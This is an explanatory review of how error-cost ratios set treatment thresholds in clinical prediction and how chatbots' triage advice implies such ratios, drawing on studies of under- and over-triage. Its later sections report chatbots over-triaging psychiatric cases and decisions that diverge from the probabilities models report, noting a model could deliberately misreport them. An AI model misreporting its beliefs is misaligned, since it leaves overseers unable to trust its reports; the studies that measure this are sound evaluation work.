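The correction is sometimes wrong to use at all. Flores and colleagues apply it when the disease produces the features that the model uses, as pneumonia produces shadows on an X-ray. In a heart attack calculator, the features, such as age and blood pressure, come before the disease. A town with younger people will have fewer heart attacks, but a calculator that includes age already accounts for that. A score of 13% still means a 13% risk, and raising the cut-off to 24% would deny treatment to people who should have it.

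The hospital can test the correction by counting how many of its own patients with scores near 24% have pneumonia. If the correction is right, about 13% of them should. With 100 such patients, the observed figure could easily be off by six or seven percentage points, and with 1,000 it could be off by about two.

### What a high score leads to

The ratio of 6.71 compares a missed pneumonia with a needless diagnosis and the treatment that follows. If a high score only sends the X-ray to a radiologist for a second look, a false alarm does much less harm. If a needless second look is a tenth as bad as a needless treatment, the ratio becomes 67 and the threshold becomes 1/68, or about 1.5%. Wynants and colleagues similarly point out that a doctor needs a higher risk to justify an invasive operation than to send a patient for magnetic resonance imaging.

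Dividing the cost of a false alarm by ten assumes that the second look is perfect. Suppose instead that it finds 90% of pneumonias and leads to needless treatment for 5% of healthy patients, the rates of Radiologist A in the earlier example. Measured in needless treatments, flagging a sick patient gains 0.9 × 6.71, minus 0.1 for the look, or about 5.9. Flagging a healthy patient costs 0.1 for the look plus 0.05 for needless treatment, or 0.15. The ratio of the gain to the cost is about 40, which gives a threshold of 2.5%. A hospital that ignored the second reader's errors would set its threshold too low.

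A change of treatment can also change the threshold, because the threshold for a preventive drug depends on how well the drug works. If a new drug prevents twice as many heart attacks as the old one, with the same side effects, a hospital that recovered its threshold from decisions about the old drug would have to halve that threshold, even though nobody's values had changed.

### One threshold from many doctors

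An AI triage system uses a single threshold, but doctors differ in their cost ratios. Suppose one doctor has a ratio of 9 and treats from a risk of 10%, while another has a ratio of 1 and treats from 50%. The threshold that combines them depends on whether the analyst averages the ratios or the risk thresholds.

| Method | Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the thresholds | 30% | 2.3 |
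| Average of the ratios | 17% | 5 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios, √(9 × 1) | 25% | 3 |

The methods give different thresholds because decisions reveal only the ratio of each doctor's two costs, and averaging costs requires a common unit. If both doctors consider a needless treatment equally bad, and that is the unit, a missed case costs 9 units for one doctor and 1 for the other, an average of 5. If they instead consider a missed case equally bad, a needless treatment costs 1/9 of a unit for one and 1 for the other, an average of 0.56, and the threshold is 36%. Averaging the thresholds assumes that the costs of the two errors add up to the same total for each doctor. None of these assumptions can be checked against the decisions. The geometric mean gives the same threshold whichever error serves as the unit.

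Averaging the ratios also gives a single cautious doctor great influence. With nine doctors at a ratio of 1 and one at 99, the average ratio is 10.8 and the threshold is 8.5%, although nine of the ten would not treat below 50%. The geometric mean gives a threshold of 39%, and the median gives 50%. A system that uses the median threshold treats the patients whom most of the doctors would treat, but the median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority disagrees.

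Whether the analyst averages thresholds or ratios hardly matters when doctors are similar. The middle 80% of the pneumonia radiologists had ratios between 5.60 and 7.91, and averaging those two end points gives a threshold of about 13% by either method. The middle two thirds of glaucoma specialists ranged more widely, from 2 to 9, and averaging those end points gives 22% by threshold and 15% by ratio. In either case, the analyst should first remove differences that come from skill or working conditions, because an average of a busy ward and a quiet one would not describe either ward.

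### Shared, local or personal?

A shared threshold treats people with the same risk the same way wherever they live. It can also draw on far more decisions than one hospital could supply, and it saves time. Wynants and colleagues accept that emergency care leaves little room for discussion, so fixed risk groups with a recommended action are useful there. But shared thresholds can still change. They describe how American heart associations lowered the threshold for preventing heart disease in 2013, how a later national guideline raised it, and how more detailed analyses have since found even the raised threshold too low.

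Differences in waiting lists or treatments can justify different thresholds on true risk, but differences in prevalence can't. Two hospitals can share a 13% threshold on true risk and still need cut-offs of 13% and 24% on the same product's scores. A threshold recovered from local decisions may also preserve local habits, such as overtreatment encouraged by fees.

The strongest case for personal thresholds is that patients fear different things. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with young children, who wants to find any dangerous cancer early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. A single cut-off would impose one man's priorities on the other. It could also put patients with risks of 12.9% and 13.1% on opposite sides, although they have almost the same reason to be treated. Wynants and colleagues therefore prefer to give patients a calibrated risk when there is time to discuss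 it, as with couples who want to know their chance of pregnancy.

Triage software usually runs before anyone has asked the patient about their preferences, which limits how well its threshold can reflect them. One solution is to have the software use a low threshold and let the doctor and patient apply the patient's own threshold afterwards. If most patients' cost ratios for treatment lie between 4 and 19, the software could flag everyone with a risk of at least 5%, while a patient's own threshold might be as high as 20%. Patients who decline treatment will have had a conversation they didn't need, so this works best where conversations take little time and effort.

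### Comparing systems when the ratio is uncertain

The recovered ratio may be too uncertain to support a single threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the pneumonia ratio ran from about 3.4 to 10, and the hospitals with the best evidence of random assignment gave 13. These figures correspond to thresholds between 7% and 23%. A buyer can still compare two products by calculating the net benefit of each across that range:

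net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. The last factor equals 1/R, so when R is 9, nine false positives cancel one true positive. A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding 30 cases per 1,000 patients with no false positives. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one.

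Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical study of men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein that can indicate prostate cancer. One man in ten has a high-grade cancer. A further test detects 40% of these cancers and gives a false positive in 10% of the other men. If only men who test positive have a biopsy, doctors find 40 cancers per 1,000 men and do 90 needless biopsies. If every man has a biopsy, they find all 100 cancers but do 900 needless biopsies.

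| Threshold | Cost ratio | Net benefit per 1,000: biopsy everyone | Net benefit per 1,000: use the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 82 | 38 |
| 5% | 19 | 53 | 35 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 4 | −125 | 18 |

Using the test is better than biopsying every man at any threshold above about 7%. People who agree that the threshold lies between 10% and 20% can therefore agree to use the test without settling on a number. A statistical model in the same invented study does better than the test. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding 39 needless biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancer.

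Someone has to choose the range. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before a biopsy. In the ovarian cancer example, Wynants and colleagues suggest that a cautious person might go as low as 1%, and say the upper limit in medicine rarely exceeds 50%. A recovered ratio and its confidence interval give a less arbitrary range if the analyst has already corrected for the action and setting.

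A buyer can't choose the threshold by finding where net benefit is greatest on a decision curve. Net benefit in the last column falls from 38 to 18, even though the test finds the same 40 cancers throughout, because each needless biopsy counts for more at a higher threshold. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, show that net benefits at different thresholds are not comparable without further assumptions. They also suggest plotting the highest net benefit that a model could reach after recalibration. If that curve is far above the model's own, the buyer should correct the scores before rejecting the product.

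If the curves of two products cross within the range, the buyer needs a way to average over that range. The Brier score averages over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, so it gives thresholds between 50% and 60% as much weight as those between 7% and 17%. Flores and colleagues derived a version that averages only over a chosen range. Many familiar measures are less suitable. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures on two criteria: whether correct probabilities give the best expected score, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the costs of errors. Seventeen of the measures meet both criteria, while the widely used F1 score meets neither.

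### When staff can't act on every alert

Suppose the second-look threshold of 1.5% flags 300 of every 1,000 patients, but radiologists have time for only 100 second looks. These should go to the 100 patients at greatest risk. If the last of them has a risk of 8%, the effective cut-off is 8% rather than the 1.5% implied by the cost ratio. Even on a quiet day, the cut-off should not drop below 1.5%, because second looks at patients below that risk would do more harm than good. The hospital should therefore use the higher of the decision threshold and the cut-off that fills the available second looks.

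The ratio is still useful because it shows how much is lost by the limit on radiologist time. At a ratio of 67, a second look at one more patient with an 8% risk has an expected gain of 0.08 × 67, or about 5.4, and an expected loss of 0.92, both measured in needless looks. The net gain of about 4.4 is an argument for finding more radiologist time.

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much of a model's net benefit remains when capacity is limited. In one of their examples, a hospital has three free intensive care beds. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false positive then does more harm, because it occupies a bed that a surgical patient could have used. The best policy therefore has a higher threshold for converted beds than for ordinary ones.

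Staff may also stop responding if too many alerts are false. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea in which the median respondent wanted at least 28.5% of alerts to be correct, or no more than 2.5 false alarms per true one. This limit is an average over all alerts, so it does not imply a cost ratio of 2.5. But if staff ignore alerts when the system exceeds the limit, lowering the cut-off that far has no benefit.

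Ratigan and colleagues draw both limits as straight lines on the ROC graph and compare systems only in the area that satisfies both. The allowable false alarm rate falls quickly as the disease becomes rarer. If software catches 90% of cases and 28.5% of its alerts must be correct, it can flag up to 12% of healthy patients when one patient in 20 is ill, but only 2.3% when one in 100 is. If a ward can respond to only 40 alerts and 51 patients need help, 11 will not get help even if the software is perfect.

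*Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study protocol on an inherited connective tissue disorder, plans to use simulation, first finding the best threshold and then varying clinic capacity from 10 to 100 new patients a month. This will show when the clinic becomes the bottleneck, but the best threshold may be higher in a small clinic. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review, addresses this problem by recommending simulation to work out how the best threshold changes with the number of beds and staff.

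### Asking for the ratio, or calculating it

A hospital could ask doctors directly how many false alarms one true case is worth, instead of inferring the ratio from their decisions. In the example from Vickers and colleagues, a urologist would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. One of the ten finds the cancer and nine are needless, so the ratio is 9 and the threshold is 10%. Asking is quick, and the question can be about the exact action that the software will trigger. But stated numbers change with the wording of the question, as the clot and tuberculosis studies found. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking only for the highest and lowest numbers that seem sensible, which suits a decision curve. Doctors can also choose a threshold from a table of results at different thresholds, like the results that Mittman's team calculated for heparin.

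Counting the errors in current practice does not measure a cost ratio, because the number of each kind of error depends on skill and prevalence as well as values. Hendrix (2020), in *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, estimated that American radiologists miss one cancer and falsely recall 109 women for every 1,000 screened, and took this to mean that 100 false positives are acceptable for each false negative. Radiologists A and B in the pneumonia example both had a cost ratio of 6.71, but counting errors would give A a ratio of about 10 (49 needless diagnoses for 5 missed cases) and B a ratio of about 5 (82 for 15).

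Hendrix also calculated the best cut-offs directly by simulating women's lives from age 50 and measuring outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). An extra percentage point of sensitivity was worth between 1.6 and 5 points of specificity, depending on how sensitive screening already was. The slope formula converts these values to cost ratios of about 270 to 830 at a prevalence of 0.6%, far above 100.

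At their best cut-offs, the 28 AI programs that Hendrix compared gained between 540 and 860 quality-adjusted life years per 10,000 women, compared with no screening. Cut-offs based on the ratio of 100 gained 530 fewer on average, and the loss was statistically significant for 24 of the 28 programs. The dissertation's abstract nevertheless describes the outcomes as not substantially different. The simulation also has a weakness in how it values a false positive, which it treats as two weeks of slightly reduced quality of life. If the true harm were three times as great, the implied ratio would be a third as high.

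Bench calculated costs in dollars for the atrial fibrillation program. A false positive leads to a confirmatory test and a doctor's appointment, which together cost about $690. A false negative leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, which costs $44,929 to treat.

| Yearly risk of stroke if missed | Cost of a false negative | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,123 | 1.6 | 38.1% |
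| 3.7% | $1,662 | 2.4 | 29.3% |
| 5.5% | $2,471 | 3.6 | 21.8% |

Anyone can check these thresholds and update them when a price changes, which is not possible with a ratio inferred from behaviour. But the thresholds depend on which costs the calculation leaves out. Bench calls the calculation a toy model and sets the cost of a true positive to zero. By the paper's own prices, confirming a true case and treating it for a year costs about $4,100, including the expense of bleeding caused by the drugs. The cost of a missed case should be measured against the cost of a case found and treated. In dollars, missing the case would then be cheaper at every stroke risk in the table, and no threshold would justify acting. This absurd result arises because the price of treating a stroke does not include the harm to the person who has it.

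Inferring the cost ratio from doctors' decisions can capture harms that no price list includes, but it also captures their mistakes, so comparing the methods is more informative than relying on any one of them. If a calculation gives a threshold of 3% and doctors' behaviour implies 25%, the hospital can work out how large an omitted harm would have to be to explain the gap, as in the tuberculosis example, and ask whether anyone believes the harm is that large.

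### When the tool shapes the decisions it learns from

Practice changes, so a hospital may want to recover the ratio every year. But once doctors see the software's advice, their decisions partly repeat it. Suppose a safer drug arrives and doctors would now prefer to treat from a risk of 8%. If they mostly follow software that recommends treatment from 13%, the 50% point stays near 13% and the hospital concludes that the doctors' priorities have not changed.

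The threshold can also drift without any change in values. Suppose some patients refuse treatment, which puts the 50% point at 1.1 times the software's cut-off. If the hospital adopts the new figure each year, refusals raise the cut-off again at every update. After five updates, the cut-off has risen from 13% to 21%, and the ratio has fallen from 6.7 to 3.8.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes this kind of loop, in which training data depend on decisions based on earlier predictions, from one in which the decision changes the outcome. The second kind distorts the risk scores to which the threshold applies. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hospital has a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of people with failing lungs. The hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance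 of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get the machine, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients.

Successful treatment can also make a model appear to overestimate risk. In another of their examples, a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, doctors give fluids and drugs, and the collapse never happens. Suppose that patients with a 20% risk without treatment have bad outcomes only 5% of the time because they are treated. A model retrained on those outcomes would score them at 5%, below the 13% threshold, and recommend withholding the treatment that kept them safe. Retraining can also raise the false positive rate. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research showing that this happens when people rely too heavily on a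 model and it then trains on cases it has already judged.

An audit needs a record of each score, the cut-off in force, whether the clinician saw the advice, what the clinician decided and what happened to the patient. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend tracking how often clinicians follow the advice. If they usually do, and fewer patients deteriorate than the model predicted, the model may be right and treatment may be preventing the deterioration. The most useful check on the threshold is whether the 50% point moves when the hospital changes the cut-off. If it does while patients and treatments stay the same, clinicians are following the software.

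The hospital can measure doctors' own threshold by hiding the software's advice in a random sample of cases until the doctor has decided. This does little harm near the threshold, where the two options are almost equally good. In the earlier example, an analyst needed 93 decisions to locate a perfectly consistent doctor's 10% threshold within two points. If the hospital hid the advice in 5% of cases, collecting that many decisions would take 1,860 patients, and more for real doctors, who are less consistent. Doctors who have used the software for years may also have adopted its cut-off as their own, and hiding the advice would not undo that.

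Checking the risk scores requires knowing what would happen without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, ideally trained on data from randomised trials. They also propose testing whether the software helps patients by randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to use it or not. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the software may be out of date. A cheaper variant would randomly assign wards to different cut-offs, such as 10% and 16%. This could show which cut-off gives better results, but if one finds more cases and the other causes fewer needless treatments, the hospital still needs a cost ratio to choose between them.

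## What error costs are implied when language models give triage advice?

A man who notices blood in his urine may now ask a chatbot built on a language model whether to go to the emergency department. The chatbot's advice implies a cost ratio, as a doctor's decisions do, but usually nobody chose that ratio, because the chatbot's tendency to send people to hospital is a by-product of its training.

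A language model's implied ratio of error costs is easier to recover than a doctor's in one respect. An analyst can ask the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer influences the other, and can repeat this for thousands of cases.

### Half of the emergencies missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by varying the patient's race and sex and sometimes adding an obstacle to care or a remark such as a friend's reassurance. The chatbot had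 to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

The chatbot recommended less urgent care in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to cases that physicians had judged appropriate only for the emergency department. These cases covered just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two tests gives a miss rate of 17%, so the 52% is not a reliable estimate for emergencies in general.

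The chatbot erred in the other direction on the mildest cases. It advised a doctor's appointment in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home, but never an emergency visit. A four-level scale has three cut-offs, and a low cut-off for appointments can be reasonable because an unnecessary appointment is a much smaller burden than an unnecessary emergency visit.

### Recovering a ratio from the model's own probabilities

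In their study of emergency triage, Yamin and colleagues reused these cases to test whether models miss emergencies because they misjudge the risk or because of how they weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers), for a total of 18 configurations. In separate queries, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a yes-or-no decision on going to the emergency department immediately. They then used a logistic curve to infer the cost ratio.

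This does not require knowing the correct answers, so the researchers could use all 1,248 case variants, including those where physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department.

They did need correct answers to measure how well the models ranked patients by risk. On the main set of 576 variants, the areas under the ROC curve were between 0.95 and 0.99, which means that a model would assign a random emergency a higher probability than a random other case at least 95% of the time. When the researchers added the textbook cases and counted the uncertain cases as emergencies, the areas fell to between 0.86 and 0.94. The higher figures are less impressive than they look because all 64 emergencies in the main set are variants of the same two cases, an asthma attack and ketoacidosis.

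When the prompt stated no priorities, the recovered ratios all favoured avoiding missed emergencies, some moderately and others strongly. They varied widely between models, and also between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that raised the reasoning level to get better answers could therefore unintentionally change how many patients it sends to the emergency department.

### Was the cost ratio to blame?

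ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, one of the six models. Yamin and colleagues plotted the product's published true positive rate of 48% and false positive rate of about 10% on that model's ROC graph. They conclude that an unstated preference for avoiding needless referrals can explain much of the under-triage. Their evidence is that GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital when the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral.

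However, the number of needless referrals did not increase, although a change in the cost ratio alone should normally have produced more of them. An improvement without more needless referrals suggests that the original decisions made poor use of the model's ability to rank patients. The other models' results support this interpretation. They caught 94% to 100% of emergencies with false positive rates of 12% to 28%, and a change in the cost ratio alone is unlikely to raise detection from 48% to 94% while raising false positives only from 10% to 12%.

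The product's error rates don't even show that it treated needless referrals as worse than missed emergencies. It caught 31 of the 64 emergencies and needlessly referred about 51 of the other 512 cases, so emergencies made up 38% of the cases it referred and 7% of those it did not. If it used the best cut-off for its limited ability to tell these cases apart, its threshold was between those two figures, which implies that a missed emergency was 1.6 to 14 times as costly as a needless referral. Yamin and colleagues infer a much lower ratio because they compare the product with a more accurate curve, which is the same kind of mistake as assuming that every radiologist is equally skilled.

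Yamin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false positive rate, and that it may not have followed any single cost ratio. They also could not reproduce the product, because the tested version is no longer available and its instructions and safeguards are not public.

The answer format may also have contributed. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave an asthma case to five other models, 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Gemini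 3.1 Pro's letter choices would therefore imply a low cost for a missed asthma attack relative to a false alarm, while its free-text answers would imply a high one.

The format cannot be the whole explanation. With the exact prompts from the original study, which also required a letter answer, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 32 responses about the two conditions, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16. Across all 17 scenarios that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, replacing the exam-style prompts with ordinary patient messages and free-text answers raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. Two of the models they tested also judged the free-text answers.

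### Chatbots that err towards urgency

Most chatbots have the opposite tendency in psychiatric cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 112 written cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). In 763 of their 786 errors, they recommended more urgent care than necessary. The pattern was similar when they wrote a sentence instead of choosing a letter.

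The chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order of urgency but placed their cut-offs differently. Those that missed fewer emergencies over-triaged more (the correlation between the two errors was −0.73), as we would expect from decision-makers who have similar skill but weigh the errors differently. Weilnhammer and colleagues then worked out a correction for each chatbot's cut-offs and applied it to newly worded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved and the chatbots did not miss more emergencies than before, but the correction might not work as well on new cases.

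Over-triage would probably be more common in ordinary use, because far fewer than a quarter of the people who ask a chatbot about their mental health need immediate care. The study's messages were also unusually informative, with a median length of 564 words. A language model wrote them to include every fact needed for the decision, whereas someone in a crisis may leave out the most important one.

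Differences between chatbots can also come from skill. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems.

| Model | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |

Grok 4.1 had the most under-triage and the most over-triage. As with the pneumonia radiologists, this suggests lower accuracy and not just a different cost ratio. The differences in over-triage are small enough to be due to chance, but they show no sign of a trade-off between the two errors.

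### What happens when the prompt states a ratio?

If a model has learned an unsuitable cost ratio, the simplest remedy is to put a better one in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios in their triage study, from 1:100, where a needless referral is 100 times as bad as a missed emergency, to 100:1, where the reverse is true. They then inferred the ratio from the new decisions to see whether it matched the one in the prompt.

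| Model and setting | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but not far enough |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with little or no reasoning | Hardly moved |

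The advice from the models in the last row implied a high cost ratio whatever the prompt specified. At a ratio of 1:100, the threshold is 99%, so they should have referred almost nobody. If a hospital typed its priorities into such a system, the advice would change little, and the hospital would discover this only by testing the system.

The Claude models fell short mainly at extreme ratios, which could be partly a measurement problem. A ratio of 100 implies a threshold of 1%. If a model never reports a probability below 3%, it will refer every patient whether its threshold is 1% or 3%, so an analyst cannot tell a ratio of 100 from one of 32.

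The prompt that Yamin and colleagues print is close to a mathematical formula, although they describe their instructions as ordinary language. It lists a cost of 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, mentions training in decision analysis, and instructs the model to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. A vaguer instruction, such as to err on the side of caution, might work less well. Stating the threshold itself, such as 9%, produced similar results to stating the costs.

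An earlier study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found that stated costs controlled models' decisions less reliably. It tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Stated costs usually moved the cost ratios recovered from their decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

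When asked to report their own cost ratios, the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed diagnosis was than a false one. Combined with the models' probabilities, the self-reported ratios correctly predicted between 24% and 58% of decisions, depending on the model, while the recovered ratios predicted between 61% and 82%. Some models deferred almost every time, and any costs that make deferral the best choice would predict those decisions well, so the higher figures do not necessarily show that the models weighed costs carefully.

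### Smaller models and the size of the number

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen and two Llama models, all older models whose weights are public. The models classified 768 women as at high or low risk of developing diabetes within five years. The prompts stated 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in three equivalent wordings.

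The researchers ran two tests on each combination of model and wording. Raising the stated cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should make "high" more likely, and raising the stated cost of a false alarm from 2 to 20 times that of a missed case should make "low" more likely. Only 2 of the 12 combinations passed both tests. They were the two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, with the original wording.

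In eight of the other combinations, a bigger number mainly pushed the answers in one direction, whichever error it described. Qwen-2.5-32B even moved towards "low" when one alternative wording called a missed diagnosis more serious. The models seem to have reacted to the large number without connecting it to the right error. The effects were modest even in the two successful combinations. In Llama-3.1-70B, the tenfold increase in the cost of a missed case roughly doubled the odds of a "high" answer, and the tenfold increase in the cost of a false alarm cut them by about a fifth.

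These results are compatible with the success of GPT-5.4 and the models that reason before answering. Liu and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and the models with reasoning turned off in the triage study also responded weakly. The task may also have contributed, because judging whether a risk is "high" is different from deciding whether to act on it, as in the heparin survey. Liu and colleagues plan to test explicit decisions about whether to act next.

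Training can make small models more consistent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied six models of up to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Before training, the models often chose actions that contradicted their own stated probabilities. They also changed those probabilities when only the costs had changed, although a more serious consequence does not make an event more likely. The researchers trained each model on examples that paired its original probability with the action that had the lowest expected cost. The models' decisions became much more consistent, including in subject areas and wordings that were not in the training examples.

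The same researchers also trained the models to report a probability without recommending an action when a prompt left out one of the costs. This makes sense because one cost alone does not determine a threshold. But a public chatbot cannot wait for someone with chest pain to provide a cost ratio. The triage study recommends that a system without stated priorities either ask for them or use a clearly stated default that puts safety first. A default is more practical in an emergency, but somebody still has to decide how cautious it should be.

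### Setting the cut-off outside the model

Yamin and colleagues also describe a method in which software, rather than the model, applies the ratio. Clinicians at a hospital choose a ratio, such as 5, and review a sample of local cases to decide which patients needed emergency care. The software then tries different cut-offs on the model's reported probabilities and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, counting each missed emergency as five needless referrals. For later patients, the model provides only a probability, and the software applies the cut-off.

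The fitted cut-off allows for poor calibration, which the researchers found in most of the models. A ratio stated in the prompt needs a similar correction. If a model's risk estimates are twice the true risk, a hospital that wants the results of a ratio of 5 would have to state a ratio of 2. For the same reason, two models with the same recovered ratio can refer patients at different levels of true risk.

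How well the cut-off works depends on which cases were reviewed. If the emergencies in the sample cover only a few conditions, as in the main set of 576 variants, the cut-off may suit only those conditions.

### Do models act on the probabilities they report?

A cost ratio inferred from the probabilities a model reports is meaningful only if those probabilities reflect the beliefs it acts on. A model could give a plausible probability when asked but rely on other information when making a decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests for this mismatch in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using the same four models and four diagnostic tasks as the steering study.

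The first test examines a model's decisions about patients to whom it assigns the same probability of illness. If that probability includes everything the model used to judge their risk, the decisions should not help predict which of them are ill. They did help in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decisions to the reported probabilities reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Emergency doctors' decisions about patients with stomach bleeding showed the same pattern. For both doctors and models, this extra information means that the 50% point can give the wrong cost ratio.

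The second test checks whether a model becomes more likely to diagnose illness as its reported probability of illness rises. Nine combinations showed clear evidence of this, one (Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever) failed, and the other six were inconclusive. Passing both tests would show only that a model's decisions are consistent with the probabilities it reports. A model that deliberately misreports those probabilities could still pass.

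The steering study provides further evidence that unaided decisions do not rest entirely on the probabilities the models report. When the researchers gave each model the probability it had reported earlier and asked it to decide again, the models deferred less often and their implied costs changed. If they had already been acting on those probabilities, their decisions should have stayed the same. With high reasoning, GPT-5's decisions matched a single set of costs in every case, up from 75% without the number. Seeing a probability may have led the models to treat a medical question as a calculation.

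Studies of models' internal activity suggest that errors may arise when a model turns its assessment of a case into an answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on the ChatGPT Health cases. A simple classifier could identify emergencies almost perfectly from the models' internal activity as they read a case (area under the ROC curve 0.95 to 1.00), but it was less accurate at the point where they chose an answer letter. Liu and colleagues similarly found that their models represented both the patient's risk and which error was worse, but mostly failed to combine them correctly. Neither study changed the internal activity to see whether the answers changed, so the cause remains uncertain.

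If software applies a fixed cut-off to the reported probability, a hospital does not need to know whether the model would have acted on that number. However, this approach discards any extra information in the model's own decisions. In the heart disease task, that information reduced prediction error by an average of 16% across the four models. A hospital could test the cut-off alone against a rule that also uses the model's yes-or-no answer.
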